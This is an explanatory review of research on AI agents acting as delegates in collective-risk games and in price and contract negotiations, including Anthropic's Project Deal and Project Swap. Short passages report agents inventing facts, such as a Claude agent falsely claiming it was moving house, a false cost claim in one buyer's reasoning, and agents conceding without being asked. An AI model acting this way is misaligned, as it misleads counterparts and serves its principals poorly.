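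Direct players in the same position could still rescue the group. With 70 coins in the account and one round left, the three who have kept contributing could give 4, 4 and 2. Each of them has 22 coins left, which are worth only 11 on average if the group fails. Someone who gives 4 and saves the group keeps 18. Giving half and giving nothing are worth the same before the game starts, but once people have contributed most of the coins needed, giving the rest is worth far more than stopping. Dan, who has 24 coins left, would also do better to give 4 and keep 20 than to face an even chance of losing all 24.

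Dan's delegate did what he asked, but not what he would have wanted in the final round. Four slightly incompatible plans are enough to cause this, even if every delegate works correctly and no principal is especially selfish.

Groups that overshoot the target don't make up for groups that fall short. If one group's delegates keep paying after reaching the target of 80 coins and end up at 100, the extra 20 are wasted and can't help another group that stopped at 76. Terrucha and colleagues describe the problem as a lack of precision, not accuracy. Delegating groups aimed roughly at the target, but their totals varied widely, while those of direct players clustered around 80. If totals scatter evenly around an average of 80, about half of the groups will fall short, which is close to what happened to delegates with five options.

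Principals could aim higher to be safe, but that gets expensive. If totals varied with a standard deviation of 15 coins, groups would have to aim for about 99 coins to reach 80 nine times out of ten. Each member would then keep about 15 coins on average, before subtracting losses in the groups that still failed. That is far more than the 4 coins members can expect at 90% risk if nobody contributes, but less than the 20 they can expect at 50% risk. Imprecise delegates therefore remain useful when a failure would be disastrous, but can make cooperating worse than not contributing when the risk is moderate.

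Individual play also shows that direct players corrected course as they went. Terrucha and colleagues sorted everyone's ten-round record into four types. Fair contributors, who gave about 2 coins every round, were the most common in all conditions. Many direct players were early contributors, who gave more than 2 coins at first and less later. Such players can ease off when they see that the target is within reach. Delegates were rarely early contributors and more often gave too much or too little throughout.

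Because of those steady extremes, the amounts left to members of the same group varied significantly more under delegation, with three options and with five. In an extreme case, two delegates give 4 coins in every round and two give nothing. The group reaches exactly 80 coins, but two principals are left with nothing and the other two with 40 coins each. Conditional programs can produce this pattern on their own, because a delegate that makes up for low contributions keeps doing so as long as the others give too little.

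These results are hard to compare with those from 2022. Terrucha and colleagues point out that the earlier groups had six members, which makes it harder for people to coordinate, and that a 90% risk may have provoked stronger reactions to selfish players. Both would give delegates more room to improve on what people achieve. It may matter as much that the ready-made agents in the 2022 experiment stopped contributing once the group reached the target, so principals could pick a generous one without paying for a large overshoot. The later experiment had 71 delegating groups, compared with 23 in 2022, so it is the better evidence that separately written programs coordinate poorly, but it doesn't show how those programs would have done at 90% risk.

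### After a failure

After the first game, Terrucha and colleagues told participants that they would play again with the same group. Nobody had known this in advance, so they could not have used the first game to build a reputation for the second. Everyone saw what each member had earned. Principals also saw how the others had programmed their delegates, and could then reprogram their own.

In the second game, delegates with three options averaged 79.85 coins, almost exactly the target, while many direct-play groups with three options finished far below 80. Across both sets of options, direct-play groups that had failed in the first game gave less in the second than those that had succeeded, and were less likely to reach the target. Delegating groups showed no such link between the two games. Principals whose group had failed increased their contributions compared with those whose group had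 succeeded.

Terrucha and colleagues suggest that principals treat a failure as a mistake to fix, while direct players treat it as a betrayal. Most low-contributing delegates had conditional programs, so anyone who read them could see that the low contributions weren't necessarily deliberate. Direct players had no such evidence about each other's intentions. If this explains the difference, direct players who could see each other's plans might be just as forgiving. The experiment can't separate the effect of delegating from the effect of seeing plans, because only principals saw any programs.

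Part of the pattern also has a simpler explanation. Delegating groups had mostly failed by undershooting and succeeded by overshooting. Anyone who reprogrammed a delegate to aim for 80 would therefore give more after a failure and less after a success, whatever they felt about the other players. The comparison with direct play also rests on few failures, since only 7 of the 44 direct-play groups failed the first game, compared with 29 of the 71 delegating groups.

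Terrucha and colleagues' conclusion that delegation seems fundamental to sustaining cooperation in the long run is too strong for an experiment with two games. It is also hard to reconcile with the results for direct players who had five options, since 91% of their groups reached the target both times. The results better support the narrower claim that people who have committed to a plan are less likely to give up on a group after one bad outcome. Direct players with three options who gave up may not have been acting against their own interests. At 50% risk, a group that contributes nothing can expect as many coins as one that succeeds, and a group does badly only if it starts contributing and then gives up.

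### When a flawed delegate beats a fallible player

*Committing to the wrong artificial delegate in a collective-risk dilemma* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2024) presents a theoretical model, by some of the same researchers, that is more favourable to commitment. In the model, everyone makes mistakes, and delegation changes only when they make them. People who play directly can make mistakes in any round, while principals can make them only before the game starts, and their delegates then carry out the flawed choice perfectly.

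The model has a population of 100 players who meet in groups of six, with a target of 120 and a 90% risk. Each player intends to follow one of the five strategies that the ready-made agents used in the 2022 experiment. Players occasionally copy another player, and are more likely to copy one who earns more. New strategies appear so rarely that the whole population nearly always shares one strategy. The population's success rate is the average of how often groups using each strategy reach the target, weighted by how much of the time that strategy prevails.

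Without mistakes, delegation changes nothing. Three strategies prevail about a third of the time each: always giving 2, reciprocating and compensating. In a group where everyone follows one of them, all six players give 2 units in all ten rounds and reach exactly the 120 units needed. The group therefore falls short if one player misses a contribution and no one else makes it up. Once fair players start making mistakes, they earn less and others copy them less often, so free-riders can spread.

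Delegation helps largely because it leaves fewer chances to make a mistake. Six direct players make 60 decisions in a full game. If each decision has a 5% chance of error, they have less than a 5% chance of getting all 60 right. Six principals who each pick a ready-made agent make six decisions, and have a 74% chance of getting them all right. Many of their mistakes are also harmless. A principal who means to pick the agent that always gives 2 but picks the reciprocal one by accident will see no difference as long as the others keep giving 2. Principals who write their own program have four settings to get right, so they do worse than those who pick an agent.

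The table shows the highest probability of error at which each kind of delegation does better than direct play. The last row shows the error probabilities at which most of the population delegates when players are free to choose.

| Outcome | Writing a program | Picking an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Higher success rate than direct play | up to about 16% | up to about 45% |
| Higher contributions than direct play | up to about 10% | up to about 18% |
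| Most players delegate when free to choose | up to about 9% | up to about 38% |

Picking an agent consistently does better than programming one. But when Fernández Domingos and colleagues asked participants about playing again, those who had programmed an agent were more willing to delegate than those who had picked one. People may care about control, which a model based on earnings leaves out.

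The result depends heavily on the assumption that all mistakes are equally likely. Choosing a strategy for ten rounds is probably harder than deciding whether to give 2 coins now, and someone who makes a mistake 2% of the time when playing directly might well pick the wrong agent 30% of the time. Terrucha and colleagues acknowledge that they had no experimental evidence on the real error rates and used equal ones for simplicity.

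The model leaves out the main advantage of direct play, which is that people can correct their mistakes as they go. In the model, a direct player who gives nothing by accident in round four doesn't make up for it in round five. Such corrections probably kept direct-play groups so close to the target in the 2025 experiment. The model therefore supports commitment only where people can't notice and repair their errors. It does fit the experiments on group size. Delegation stays ahead of direct play up to higher error rates in larger groups, and the experiment with six players was the one in which delegates did better.

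### Delegates that react in every round

A language model acting as a delegate can look at the record and decide afresh in every round instead of following a table that its principal filled in before the game. In principle, this should let it correct course. Huynh and colleagues tested this with five models playing the six-player game at risks from 0% to 100%. They chose models that a company might plausibly run in large numbers, rather than the most capable ones. The models did not play on behalf of a principal, and the basic prompt said that the group must reach the target but gave the models no goal of their own.

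Most of the models behaved much like fixed programs. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite gave 2 units in nearly every round at every level of risk, even at 0%, where contributing only wastes money. Groups of six copies always reached the target. Grok 4.20 groups also always reached it, but they gave away most of their money and kept contributing after they had met the target. Qwen3-235B usually gave 2 units for nine rounds and then nothing in the last. Its groups reached the target in only 2% of games, although they would have succeeded every time if each player had repeated its previous move.

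One such player could make an otherwise reliable group fail. When five copies of Gemini played with one of Qwen, they reached the target in only 11 of 30 games. The Gemini players gave exactly their share, so they had no margin when Qwen dropped out in the final round. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5, which gave slightly more than their share, could still reach the target with the same partner. A group of delegates may therefore need some margin even if every delegate can see the account, because nobody can respond to a player who drops out in the last round.

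Huynh and colleagues also told the models that only their own final payoff mattered. GPT-5.6 Luna then gave an average of 7.7 units at 10% risk and 20.1 at 90%, which is roughly how a player who cares about money should respond to the risk. Claude Haiku and Gemini gave almost nothing when there was no risk, but at 10% they still gave their usual share of about 20 units, even though keeping everything would have left them with 36 on average.

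## How a person's instructions turn into a language model's bargaining

The models in Huynh and colleagues' games did not act on anyone's behalf. When a language model bargains for a person, that person (the principal) first explains what they want. Someone turns the explanation into a prompt, the model fills in whatever the prompt leaves open, and then it exchanges offers with the other side. Some of what the principal wanted can be lost at each step. Researchers disagree about whether the prompt or the model affects the outcome more.

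### Finding out what the principal wants

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) measured how much an agent can learn from a short conversation. Employees in six offices of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, each brought in a book to give away. They spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read, and then a Claude agent tried to swap the book on a trading floor for one they would enjoy. Each employee also ranked ten books, so Anthropic could check how well the agent's ranking matched the employee's.

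The rankings agreed on 61% of pairs. A typical agent put about 27 of the 45 possible pairs of books in the right order, while guessing would get 22 or 23 right. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short chat. But if the errors are spread evenly, an agent that swaps one book for another it ranks higher will end up with the book its principal likes less about two times in five. The harm is probably smaller than this rate suggests, because an agent is most likely to misjudge a pair when its principal barely prefers one book to the other. Anthropic found that the agents traded well with the information they had, and that the market fell short mostly because they knew too little about the participants.

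In an earlier experiment, Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell, and agents then traded for them without checking back. One employee's agent bought him the same model of snowboard he already owned. The choice matched his taste very well, but the agent lacked the information that he had no use for a second one. He would have spotted the problem at once if the agent had asked him before buying.

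### What fits into a prompt

Prompts for bargaining agents can be very short. The template in *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) gives the agent a role as buyer or seller, a description of the item, a persona and a reservation price, which is the worst price the agent should accept. It may also state what each side knows about the other's reservation price. On each turn, the agent writes one to three private sentences about its strategy, then a message to the other side and either an offer or a decision to walk away.

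In a prompt like this, the principal relies on a single number to express most of what they want. Suppose Carla and Erik are each selling a bicycle and would accept no less than $40. Carla is moving out on Friday, while Erik can wait months for a better offer. If their prompts contain only the reservation price, their agents will hold out equally long, which is probably wrong for one of the sellers.

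In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra treat the prompt as a contract between principal and agent. Such contracts are always incomplete because nobody can write instructions for every contingency. With a human agent, a principal can partly make up for this with incentives, such as a commission on the sale. A commission doesn't motivate a language model, so the model's own tendencies, which the principal can't inspect, fill the gaps. They call the resulting risk "specification hazard."

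They tested how much it matters who writes a prompt by having participants write instructions for agents that would haggle over a used car, a 2020 Toyota Camry with 45,000 miles. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000, and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000. Any deal between those prices created a joint surplus of $4,000, and the price only determined how the two sides split it. Every participant wrote one prompt for a buyer and one for a seller, after seeing examples of good and bad prompts, and could simulate as many negotiations as they liked before submitting. Their agents then bargained with other participants' agents over several rounds.

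Participants earned $1 for every $1,000 of surplus, averaged over the two roles. Someone whose agents sold at $21,000 and bought at $19,000 would gain $3,000 each time and earn $3, while someone whose agents always split the surplus evenly would earn $2. Tough instructions were risky because neither side gained anything if the agents reached no agreement. A seller's agent that sold only at $21,500 would have to close more than 57% of its negotiations to gain more than one that always settled at $20,000. Outcomes clustered at an even split and at zero.

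### Who wrote the prompt

*Agentic Interactions* found no sign that people's negotiations become more alike when they use the same few models. Outcomes varied at least as much among agents as among people who negotiated over the same car in real time. Imas and colleagues matched agents with different counterparts, which shows whether an agent did well consistently or just met weak opponents. Much of the variation was associated with who had written the prompt.

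Some variation would occur even if everyone wrote the same prompt, because a language model's output is partly random. But Imas and colleagues found that the content of the prompts explained 63% of the variation in outcomes. They measured content with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The 63% figure may be somewhat too high, because embeddings often contain hundreds of numbers and can fit some of the random variation.

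The personal characteristics of the people who wrote the instructions explained about 16.9% of the variation in outcomes, which is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.41 between predicted and actual outcomes. This is a lot considering that the agents had no information about these characteristics, so gender and personality could affect the bargaining only through what people wrote.

Some characteristics had the opposite effect when people bargained for themselves. This might be because bargaining in person takes nerve, while writing a prompt takes patience and foresight. People who give way to avoid an awkward conversation don't have to face one when an agent bargains for them. In a possible parallel, De Melo and colleagues' phone sellers who taught an agent held out for more than those who bargained directly.

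*Agentic Interactions* introduces the term "machine fluency" for the ability to instruct an AI agent so that it serves one's own objective. People differed considerably in this ability, and their characteristics predicted how well they did. The reversed effects suggest that machine fluency isn't just ordinary bargaining skill, and that someone can be good at one and bad at the other. Machine fluency could therefore become a new source of inequality that disadvantages even some good negotiators.

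The experiment can't fully separate people's skill at writing prompts from their preferences about how to bargain. Imas and colleagues paid everyone to maximize surplus so that differences in outcomes would not reflect differences in what people wanted. But with only about a dollar at stake, someone who dislikes driving a hard bargain might write a gentle prompt while knowing that a tougher one would earn more, and their low bonus would look like a lack of skill.

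Outside an experiment, principals want different things, so the price alone isn't enough to judge how fluent they are. One participant in Project Deal wanted to seem nice because he would be trading with his coworkers, and he said he wanted to facilitate trade. If his agent sold something cheaply, it may have done exactly what he hoped. Judging his fluency would require measuring instruction fidelity, by asking him whether the agent had bargained as he wanted.

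### What the model adds

Language models have bargaining habits of their own. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* cites research in which agents were more inclined than people to reach agreement, which made bargaining more efficient but possibly less equal. For example, the GPT-4o agents in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* made concessions to get their offers accepted. Whether a delegate should be allowed to concede without being asked depends on what it should be aligned to, but a principal who hasn't considered this may get a worse deal without knowing it.

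The same model can also do better in one role than in another. According to *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Hasija and Castillo found that agents did better as buyers than as suppliers because of anchoring, in which an early number pulls later offers towards it. Someone who sells a car through an agent might therefore get a worse result than someone who buys one, even if their prompts are equally good. Imas and colleagues based each participant's bonus on the average across both roles, so such a bias could not favour one participant over another.

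Models can also invent facts. In Project Deal, two agents arranged for one employee to spend a day with another's dog. One agent apologized for a slow reply, saying it had been busy moving into a new place. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing a person chatting online. The invention did no harm, and the day with the dog went ahead. But a made-up detail about the condition of a used car could mislead the buyer and leave the seller to deal with the complaint.

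Even an agent with exact numbers can misuse them. In one negotiation from *Who Should Know What?* (2026), two agents built on GPT-5.1 had full information. The item was worth 41.4 to the buyer and cost the seller 35, so any price in between would have benefited both. The seller asked for 70, the buyer offered 32, and the seller came down to 55. The buyer accepted, even though it would have lost 13.6 at that price. The drop to 55 may have looked like a generous concession after the opening demand of 70.

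In another negotiation, where the agents had the least information, a seller built on Claude Sonnet 5 turned down a final offer of 26 although its cost was 22.4. The item was worth 26.6 to the buyer, so a deal would have given the seller 3.6 and the buyer 0.6. A false claim about the seller's cost also appeared in the buyer's private reasoning.

Two transcripts are too few to show how common such mistakes are, but they do show that protecting a principal from losses is easier than getting them a good deal. A safeguard in the experiment blocked the first trade because the buyer would have lost by it, which a program can check by comparing the price with the buyer's reservation price. But both agents still ended up with nothing, when a sensible price would have given them 6.4 to share.

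### A stronger model gets better prices

Project Deal tested how much the choice of model matters. In December 2025, Anthropic recruited 69 employees in its San Francisco office and gave each a budget of $100. Claude asked them what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to behave. Anthropic used the answers to write a prompt for each agent. The agents then posted listings, made offers and closed deals on Slack, and the employees could not step in while the market was open.

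Anthropic ran four versions of this market in parallel, with the same people and the same goods. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's frontier model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Only one of the all-Opus markets counted, and participants didn't know which one or how the four differed. In that market, more than 500 items were listed, and the agents made 186 deals totaling just over $4,000. The participants then met and exchanged the goods.

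In the mixed markets, people with an Opus agent completed about two more deals on average than people with a Haiku agent. Across 782 deals in the four markets, Opus also sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less. Each difference is about a fifth of the median price of $12.

Comparing sales of the same items gives a somewhat larger effect for sellers. Forty-four items sold in both mixed markets, through Opus in one and Haiku in the other, and Opus got $3.64 more on average. Some gaps were much wider, as with a lab-grown ruby. Opus asked $60 for it, and several interested agents bid the price up to $65. Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby, and a buyer bargained it down to $35.

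These estimates are fairly convincing because Anthropic assigned the models at random and compared the same people and items. But they cover only items that sold, and Anthropic warns that they may overstate the effect on price if Opus was also better at finding promising deals. That would still benefit the person Opus represented, but part of the gain would come from finding better deals rather than from haggling.

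The average price was $24.18 when an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent, compared with $18.63 when both agents were Opus. Much of this $5.55 gap probably reflects differences in the goods. After accounting for which items sold, Anthropic found that having Haiku cost a buyer $2.45, which is a better guide to the cost of a weaker agent.

### A disadvantage people didn't notice

After the trading, Anthropic showed participants their results from all four markets and asked them to rate the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, where 4 meant equally fair to both parties. Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and those made by Haiku agents 4.06. Participants were about 0.2 points more satisfied with their Opus deals on a seven-point scale, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

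This is more striking because participants could see what their other agents had achieved, although not which model had produced each result. Someone who sees only that their ruby sold for $35 normally can't know that another agent would have got $65.

Still, people may sometimes be able to tell the difference. Twenty-eight participants had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When they ranked their overall results, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku. Anthropic couldn't rule out chance, but with so few people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for statistical significance. Even if 60% of people could tell which agent had served them better, an experiment this small usually wouldn't produce a significant result.

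The loss was also small enough to overlook. Participants made about five deals each in the real market, counting purchases and sales. At roughly $2.50 a deal, a weaker agent would have cost them about $13, and they may have cared more about getting rid of a bicycle or finding a book they wanted. A similar percentage loss on a car would be harder to overlook, but only for someone who knew what a better agent would have achieved, and most people will see only one result.

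### Whether the prompt or the model matters more

Project Deal seems to contradict *Agentic Interactions*, by Imas and colleagues. In Project Deal, Anthropic found that people who told their agents to bargain aggressively didn't do significantly better, and concluded that the quality of the model mattered much more. Imas and colleagues found that using better models made little difference. Anthropic acknowledged some tension with their results.

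The two studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Imas and colleagues measured how much of the variation in how well people's agents did was explained by their prompts. If everyone uses the same model, the model can't explain any of that variation, however much it affects the average result. Anthropic compared average results under two models. Prompts could explain most of the differences between people using the same model, even if switching to a better model helped them all.

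This doesn't explain why better models made so little difference to the car sales. The two tasks may have called for different abilities. The agents that traded the car had one counterpart, one item and a narrow price range. With a well-tested playbook, a weaker model may negotiate that kind of sale nearly as well as a stronger one. Project Deal's agents had to search hundreds of listings and deal with several bidders in ordinary language, which leaves more room for a capable model to do better. The gap in ability between the models also matters, and Anthropic compared its strongest model with its smallest.

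Participants also had very different amounts of control over their prompts. Imas and colleagues' participants wrote their own and could test them as often as they liked, so careful writers could gain an advantage. Project Deal's participants answered questions, and Anthropic produced the prompts from their answers. Someone who wouldn't have thought to mention a minimum price could give one when Claude asked. This may have removed much of the effect of machine fluency. If so, a good interview could protect people who aren't good at writing prompts, though nobody has tested this by giving the same people both methods.

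The evidence that aggressive instructions don't work is also weaker than it looks. Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and classify whether each participant had asked for aggressive bargaining. Aggressiveness is only one feature of an instruction, while Imas and colleagues' 63% covers everything in the prompt. Participants also chose their own bargaining style, so Anthropic had to compare different people selling different things. It could compare the two models much more precisely because the same people used both.

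The table shows what this means for the results. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals calculated from Anthropic's estimates and p-values. They contain the effects that are reasonably compatible with the data.

| Outcome | Opus instead of Haiku | Aggressive instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an item sells | +6.6 points (−0.2 to +13.5) | +5.2 points (−7.7 to +18.1) |
| Price when selling | +$2.68 (+$0.26 to +$5.10) | +$0.95 (−$0.76 to +$2.66) |
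| Price when buying | −$2.45 (−$4.42 to −$0.48) | +$0.56 (−$3.33 to +$4.45) |

Aggressive instructions may have had no effect on buyers, or they may have saved them $3 per item, more than the estimated benefit of the stronger model. The effects of the instructions and the stronger model on the chance of a sale are nearly the same size, and neither is statistically significant. Project Deal therefore provides good evidence that the model matters but little evidence about whether bargaining style does.

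The $0.95 in the table also leaves out the effect of asking prices, which principals did control. Items from aggressive sellers went for about $6 more, but Anthropic attributes nearly all of this to their asking prices, which were about $26 higher on average. It makes sense to adjust for asking prices when testing whether a tough tone works, particularly since some of these sellers may have had more valuable goods. But an asking price is also an instruction, so if a seller gets more because they told the agent to ask for more, that gain is an effect of their instructions too.

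Project Swap provides a better test because Anthropic reran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, so the comparison no longer depended on which employees happened to ask for tough bargaining. The model still affected an agent's negotiating results more than the instructions did, which makes the finding harder to dismiss as a product of Project Deal's small sample. But the researchers chose these instructions, and their few variations may differ less than the prompts ordinary people write. In Imas and colleagues' experiment, some prompts may have been much worse than anything a researcher would think to try.

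The two sets of results are therefore compatible. When an AI company interviews people and prepares their agents' prompts, the remaining differences in instructions seem to matter less than the model. When people have to write a complete strategy themselves, their prompts can matter a great deal, at least in a simple negotiation. A principal whose agent already asks good questions may therefore gain more from a better model, while one who has to write the prompt from scratch may gain more from testing it. Neither will help much if the agent lacks information about its principal's preferences, which was the main problem in Project Swap.

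### Markets made up of colleagues

Both of Anthropic's markets included only its own employees, which probably makes instructions look less important than they would be elsewhere. People who work at an AI company are likely to be better than average at telling Claude what they want, so the sample may include few people with low machine fluency. They also have to keep working with the people they trade with, which discourages ruthless instructions. Anthropic notes that Project Deal's participants were volunteers and that it hadn't made the market particularly competitive.

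The sample may also affect the survey results. People who are enthusiastic about AI and about trading spare belongings with colleagues may not mind losing a few dollars, and may rate their agents generously. In the survey, 46% said they would pay for a service like this, but that is weak evidence about what the general public would pay.

The price difference between Opus and Haiku depends less on who took part, because Anthropic assigned the models at random. But Anthropic sells both models and benefits if customers believe the more capable one earns them money. Independent researchers would need to repeat the comparison with other companies' models and with strangers who have more at stake. The gap could easily be larger in such a market. Anthropic notes that businesses might try to trick an agent into revealing information or taking actions its principal doesn't want, and an agent that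 reveals a seller's minimum price could cost the seller far more than $2 or $3.

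## Whether delegates enlarge the joint gain or fight over its division

In Anthropic's Project Deal, a stronger model sold the same item for $2.68 more than a weaker one. The buyer paid that $2.68, so the higher price added nothing to the joint surplus. Negotiation researchers distinguish between claiming value, or getting a larger share of what a deal is worth, and creating value, or finding a deal that is worth more in total. If a company's purchasing agent negotiates prices down by 3%, it hasn't necessarily created value, because the suppliers may have lost as much as the company saved.

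### A trade that beats splitting the difference

Suppose Farah is letting a flat to George, and they still have to settle the length of the lease and the moving date. Farah dislikes looking for tenants, so a two-year lease is worth $600 more to her than a one-year lease. George prefers one year, which is worth $200 more to him. He would need a hotel if he couldn't move in at the start of the month, so moving in then rather than at the end of the month is worth $600 to him. Farah wants to repaint first, so the later date is worth $200 more to her.

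If they split both issues evenly, with an 18-month lease and a mid-month move, each gets half of what they wanted on each issue. Both do better if each gives way completely on the issue they care less about.

| Deal | Farah's gain | George's gain | Joint surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split both issues evenly | $400 | $400 | $800 |
| Two-year lease, early move | $600 | $600 | $1,200 |
| The same trade, with $300 more in total rent | $900 | $300 | $1,200 |
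| Farah wins both issues | $800 | $0 | $800 |

Negotiators call this kind of trade logrolling. It requires at least two issues that the sides value differently. When price is the only issue, as in the car sales, the joint surplus depends only on whether the two sides make a deal.

Even a purely selfish landlord should want the trade. If Farah accepts the early move and asks for $300 more in rent, both she and George do better than if she wins both issues. But finding the trade requires sharing information, which the other side can exploit. Once George admits that the early date is worth $600 to him, Farah knows how much she can charge for it.

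### Three kinds of trader in the same game

In the chip-trading game from *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, each of three players starts with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone. Each player has a private value between 10 cents and $1 for every other colour, so players create value by moving chips to whoever values them most. The researchers had 216 people play in groups of three, then replayed the same starting positions with groups of language models and with groups of copies of a statistical program written for the game.

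The program assigns a probability to every set of values that the other players might have. It proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself, given the chance that someone will accept. When the others accept or refuse an offer, it rules out the values that don't fit their response. It accepts any offer that leaves it better off.

These programs achieved 74% to 80% of the largest possible joint surplus, depending on the number of colours. In the game with three colours, people achieved 59% and the best language-model groups 62%. The programs did best even though they made the greediest offers, asking for more chips than they gave and often being refused. After a refusal they lost only a turn, and they learned something about the other players. They also played only with copies of themselves, which never turned down a profitable trade because it seemed unfair. People do turn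 down such trades, so the programs might do much worse with them, but the researchers never mixed people and machines in one group.

People preferred to swap equal numbers of chips, which can prevent trades that would benefit both players. Suppose both players value a green chip at 50 cents, but the first values a red chip at 60 cents and the second values it at 90 cents. Swapping one red chip for one green would cost the first player 10 cents, so two players who insist on even swaps can't trade. If the first player gives two red chips for three green ones, both gain 30 cents.

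GPT-4o's habit of making concessions also had a drawback, because it often gave away chips early that it could have used for a better trade later. The language models in this experiment date from 2024, and newer ones are better negotiators. *PieArena* (2026) found that the best agents performed at the level of MBA students in business-school negotiation cases, based on 167 human sessions and more than 25,000 negotiations between agents.

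### An advisor, a coach or a delegate

Zhu and colleagues used the same kind of game to test how much control people should keep. Their 243 participants played in groups of three, and each group played three games in random order, one with each kind of AI help. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast Google model, provided all the help, so the kinds of help differed in who had the final say, not in the model's ability. A player who used the delegate couldn't veto its move but could take back control on the next turn.

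The table compares each mode with earlier groups that had no AI. A group surplus of 1 is the largest possible total, and groups without AI averaged 0.537.

| Mode | Change in group surplus | p-value | Corrected p-value | Joint surplus per trade | Preferred by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor | +0.006 | 0.888 | 1.00 | $2.94 | 44% |
| Coach | +0.026 | 0.506 | 1.00 | $2.82 | 15% |
| Delegate | +0.084 | 0.033 | 0.10 | $3.20 | 19% |

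Only access to the delegate seemed to help. The effect had a p-value of 0.033, which would normally count as significant, but testing three modes makes a false positive more likely. Correcting for this raises the p-value to 0.10, which is suggestive at best.

Participants still preferred the advisor, and 21% would rather have had no AI. One who chose the advisor wrote, "I also like that I still have full control." This preference may be reasonable. Based on the number of trades and the average surplus per trade, a player earned only about 70 cents more in a delegate game than in an advisor game. Zhu and colleagues also avoided telling participants how well the AI played, so participants had little reason to trust it with the whole decision.

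### How people filtered the AI's offers

Zhu and colleagues attribute the delegate's advantage to a "human filter" that weakened the AI's offers in the other two modes, advisor and coach. The AI's proposed trades averaged 12 to 13 chips, compared with about 10 for people acting alone. In advisor games, players made 45% of their offers without the AI's help. When they did ask for a recommendation, they changed it 29% of the time, more often shrinking the trade than enlarging it. The coach had less influence because players had already drafted an offer before they got its feedback. Only 30.5% then changed the offer, and players stuck with their decision to accept or reject someone else's offer 96% of the time.

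Zhu and colleagues suggest that people prefer modest, balanced trades because they signal trustworthiness. Such signals matter little in a short game between strangers, but they could matter a lot between a firm and a supplier that deal every month. A delegate that ignores them might therefore create more value today but less over the following years.

The filter is real, but it doesn't explain most of the difference between the delegate and the advisor. Trades that began with the advisor's help produced an average surplus of $3.20, even after people had edited the offers, and trades proposed by the delegate produced $3.29. Almost nine-tenths of the gap in surplus per trade came from trades that people proposed without any help, which averaged $2.68 in advisor games and $3.11 in delegate games. People skipped the delegate about as often as they skipped the advisor, so the filter doesn't explain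 why their own offers were better in delegate games.

### Gains for people who didn't delegate

One possible explanation is a spillover, in which the delegate's good offers improved the game for everyone. Players who never used the delegate to make an offer earned 21.6% more than players in groups without AI, while those who did use it earned about 12% more. If the spillover is real, people who delegated helped the others in their group more than themselves, contrary to the worry that AI delegates will exploit people who don't have one.

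The evidence for this spillover is weak. The 21.6% gain has a p-value of 0.054, or 0.16 after correction, and players chose whether to delegate. Good bargainers may have preferred to play alone, and would have earned more anyway. As Zhu and colleagues point out, the advisor games had about as many high-value AI-initiated trades as the delegate games, yet players who never used the advisor earned slightly less than the baseline. Because players couldn't veto the delegate, they may also have kept the turns on which they had already spotted a good trade and handed over the rest, which would make their own offers look better without any spillover.

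The estimate of the overall gain from delegate access also has problems. Zhu and colleagues took their baseline from the 72 human groups in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, so they didn't randomly assign anyone to play without AI. The two papers also report different figures for those groups. Zhu and colleagues use 0.537, while the earlier paper gives 0.59 for the game with three colours and at least 0.54 for every version. Against a baseline of 0.59, the gain would shrink from 0.084 to about 0.03.

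Simulations give another reason to suspect that 0.084 is too high. Groups made up entirely of the AI agent scored 0.595, only 0.058 more than the human groups. In delegate games, the AI made about half of the offers, so the gain should have been smaller than 0.058, unless people and delegates do better together than either does alone. Zhu and colleagues also report gains for individual players, but these add little support because the estimated gain per player, 0.028, is just the group's gain divided by three, and the estimate for players who delegated, 0.043, is 0.028 divided by the share who did.

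Comparing the modes with each other is more reliable because the same groups played all three. Scores were 0.078 higher in delegate games than in advisor games, and 0.058 higher than in coach games. But the modes differed in time pressure as well as control. Players had 60 seconds to make an offer, and the AI took more than 10 seconds to respond. This left players less time to read the advisor's recommendation or revise an offer after the coach's feedback, whereas the delegate made the move for them. With more time, people might have made better use of the advisor.

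Zhu and colleagues also hid the use of AI from the other players, so the results show how people respond to an AI's offers when they think a person may have made them. Players who knew they faced an AI might have been more suspicious.

### Warm agents and dominant agents

Players in the chip game can't talk freely, so we can't learn much from it about how an agent's manner affects a negotiation. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) studied this through a competition in which people wrote prompts for negotiating agents. In the final round, 197 agents, all running on GPT-4o-mini, negotiated the price of a used chair, an employment contract and a rental contract. Each agent faced every other agent in both roles. The contracts covered several issues, so agents could create value by logrolling (conceding on issues they valued less in return for gains on issues they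 valued more). The competition produced 180,098 negotiations, including those from an earlier round about a used table.

The researchers had GPT-4.5 score each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and for dominance (firmness in pushing one's own interests). Agents with warmer prompts reached more deals in both price and contract negotiations. In the contract negotiations, they also earned more points for themselves and created more joint value.

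Among completed deals, however, warmer agents earned fewer points than colder ones, and warmth had no clear effect on joint value. Warmth therefore seems to have helped by preventing negotiations from breaking down rather than by helping agents find better trades. More dominant agents claimed more value in completed deals.

Breakdowns greatly reduced the joint gain. Agents failed to agree in 37% of the rental negotiations, which left each side with 500 points. The average joint total across all negotiations was 3,807 points, so completed deals must have averaged about 5,460, compared with 1,000 for a breakdown. At those values, an agent that closed 73% of its negotiations instead of 63% could give up about 300 points in every deal and still have the same average score. The average joint total would also rise by about 450 points.

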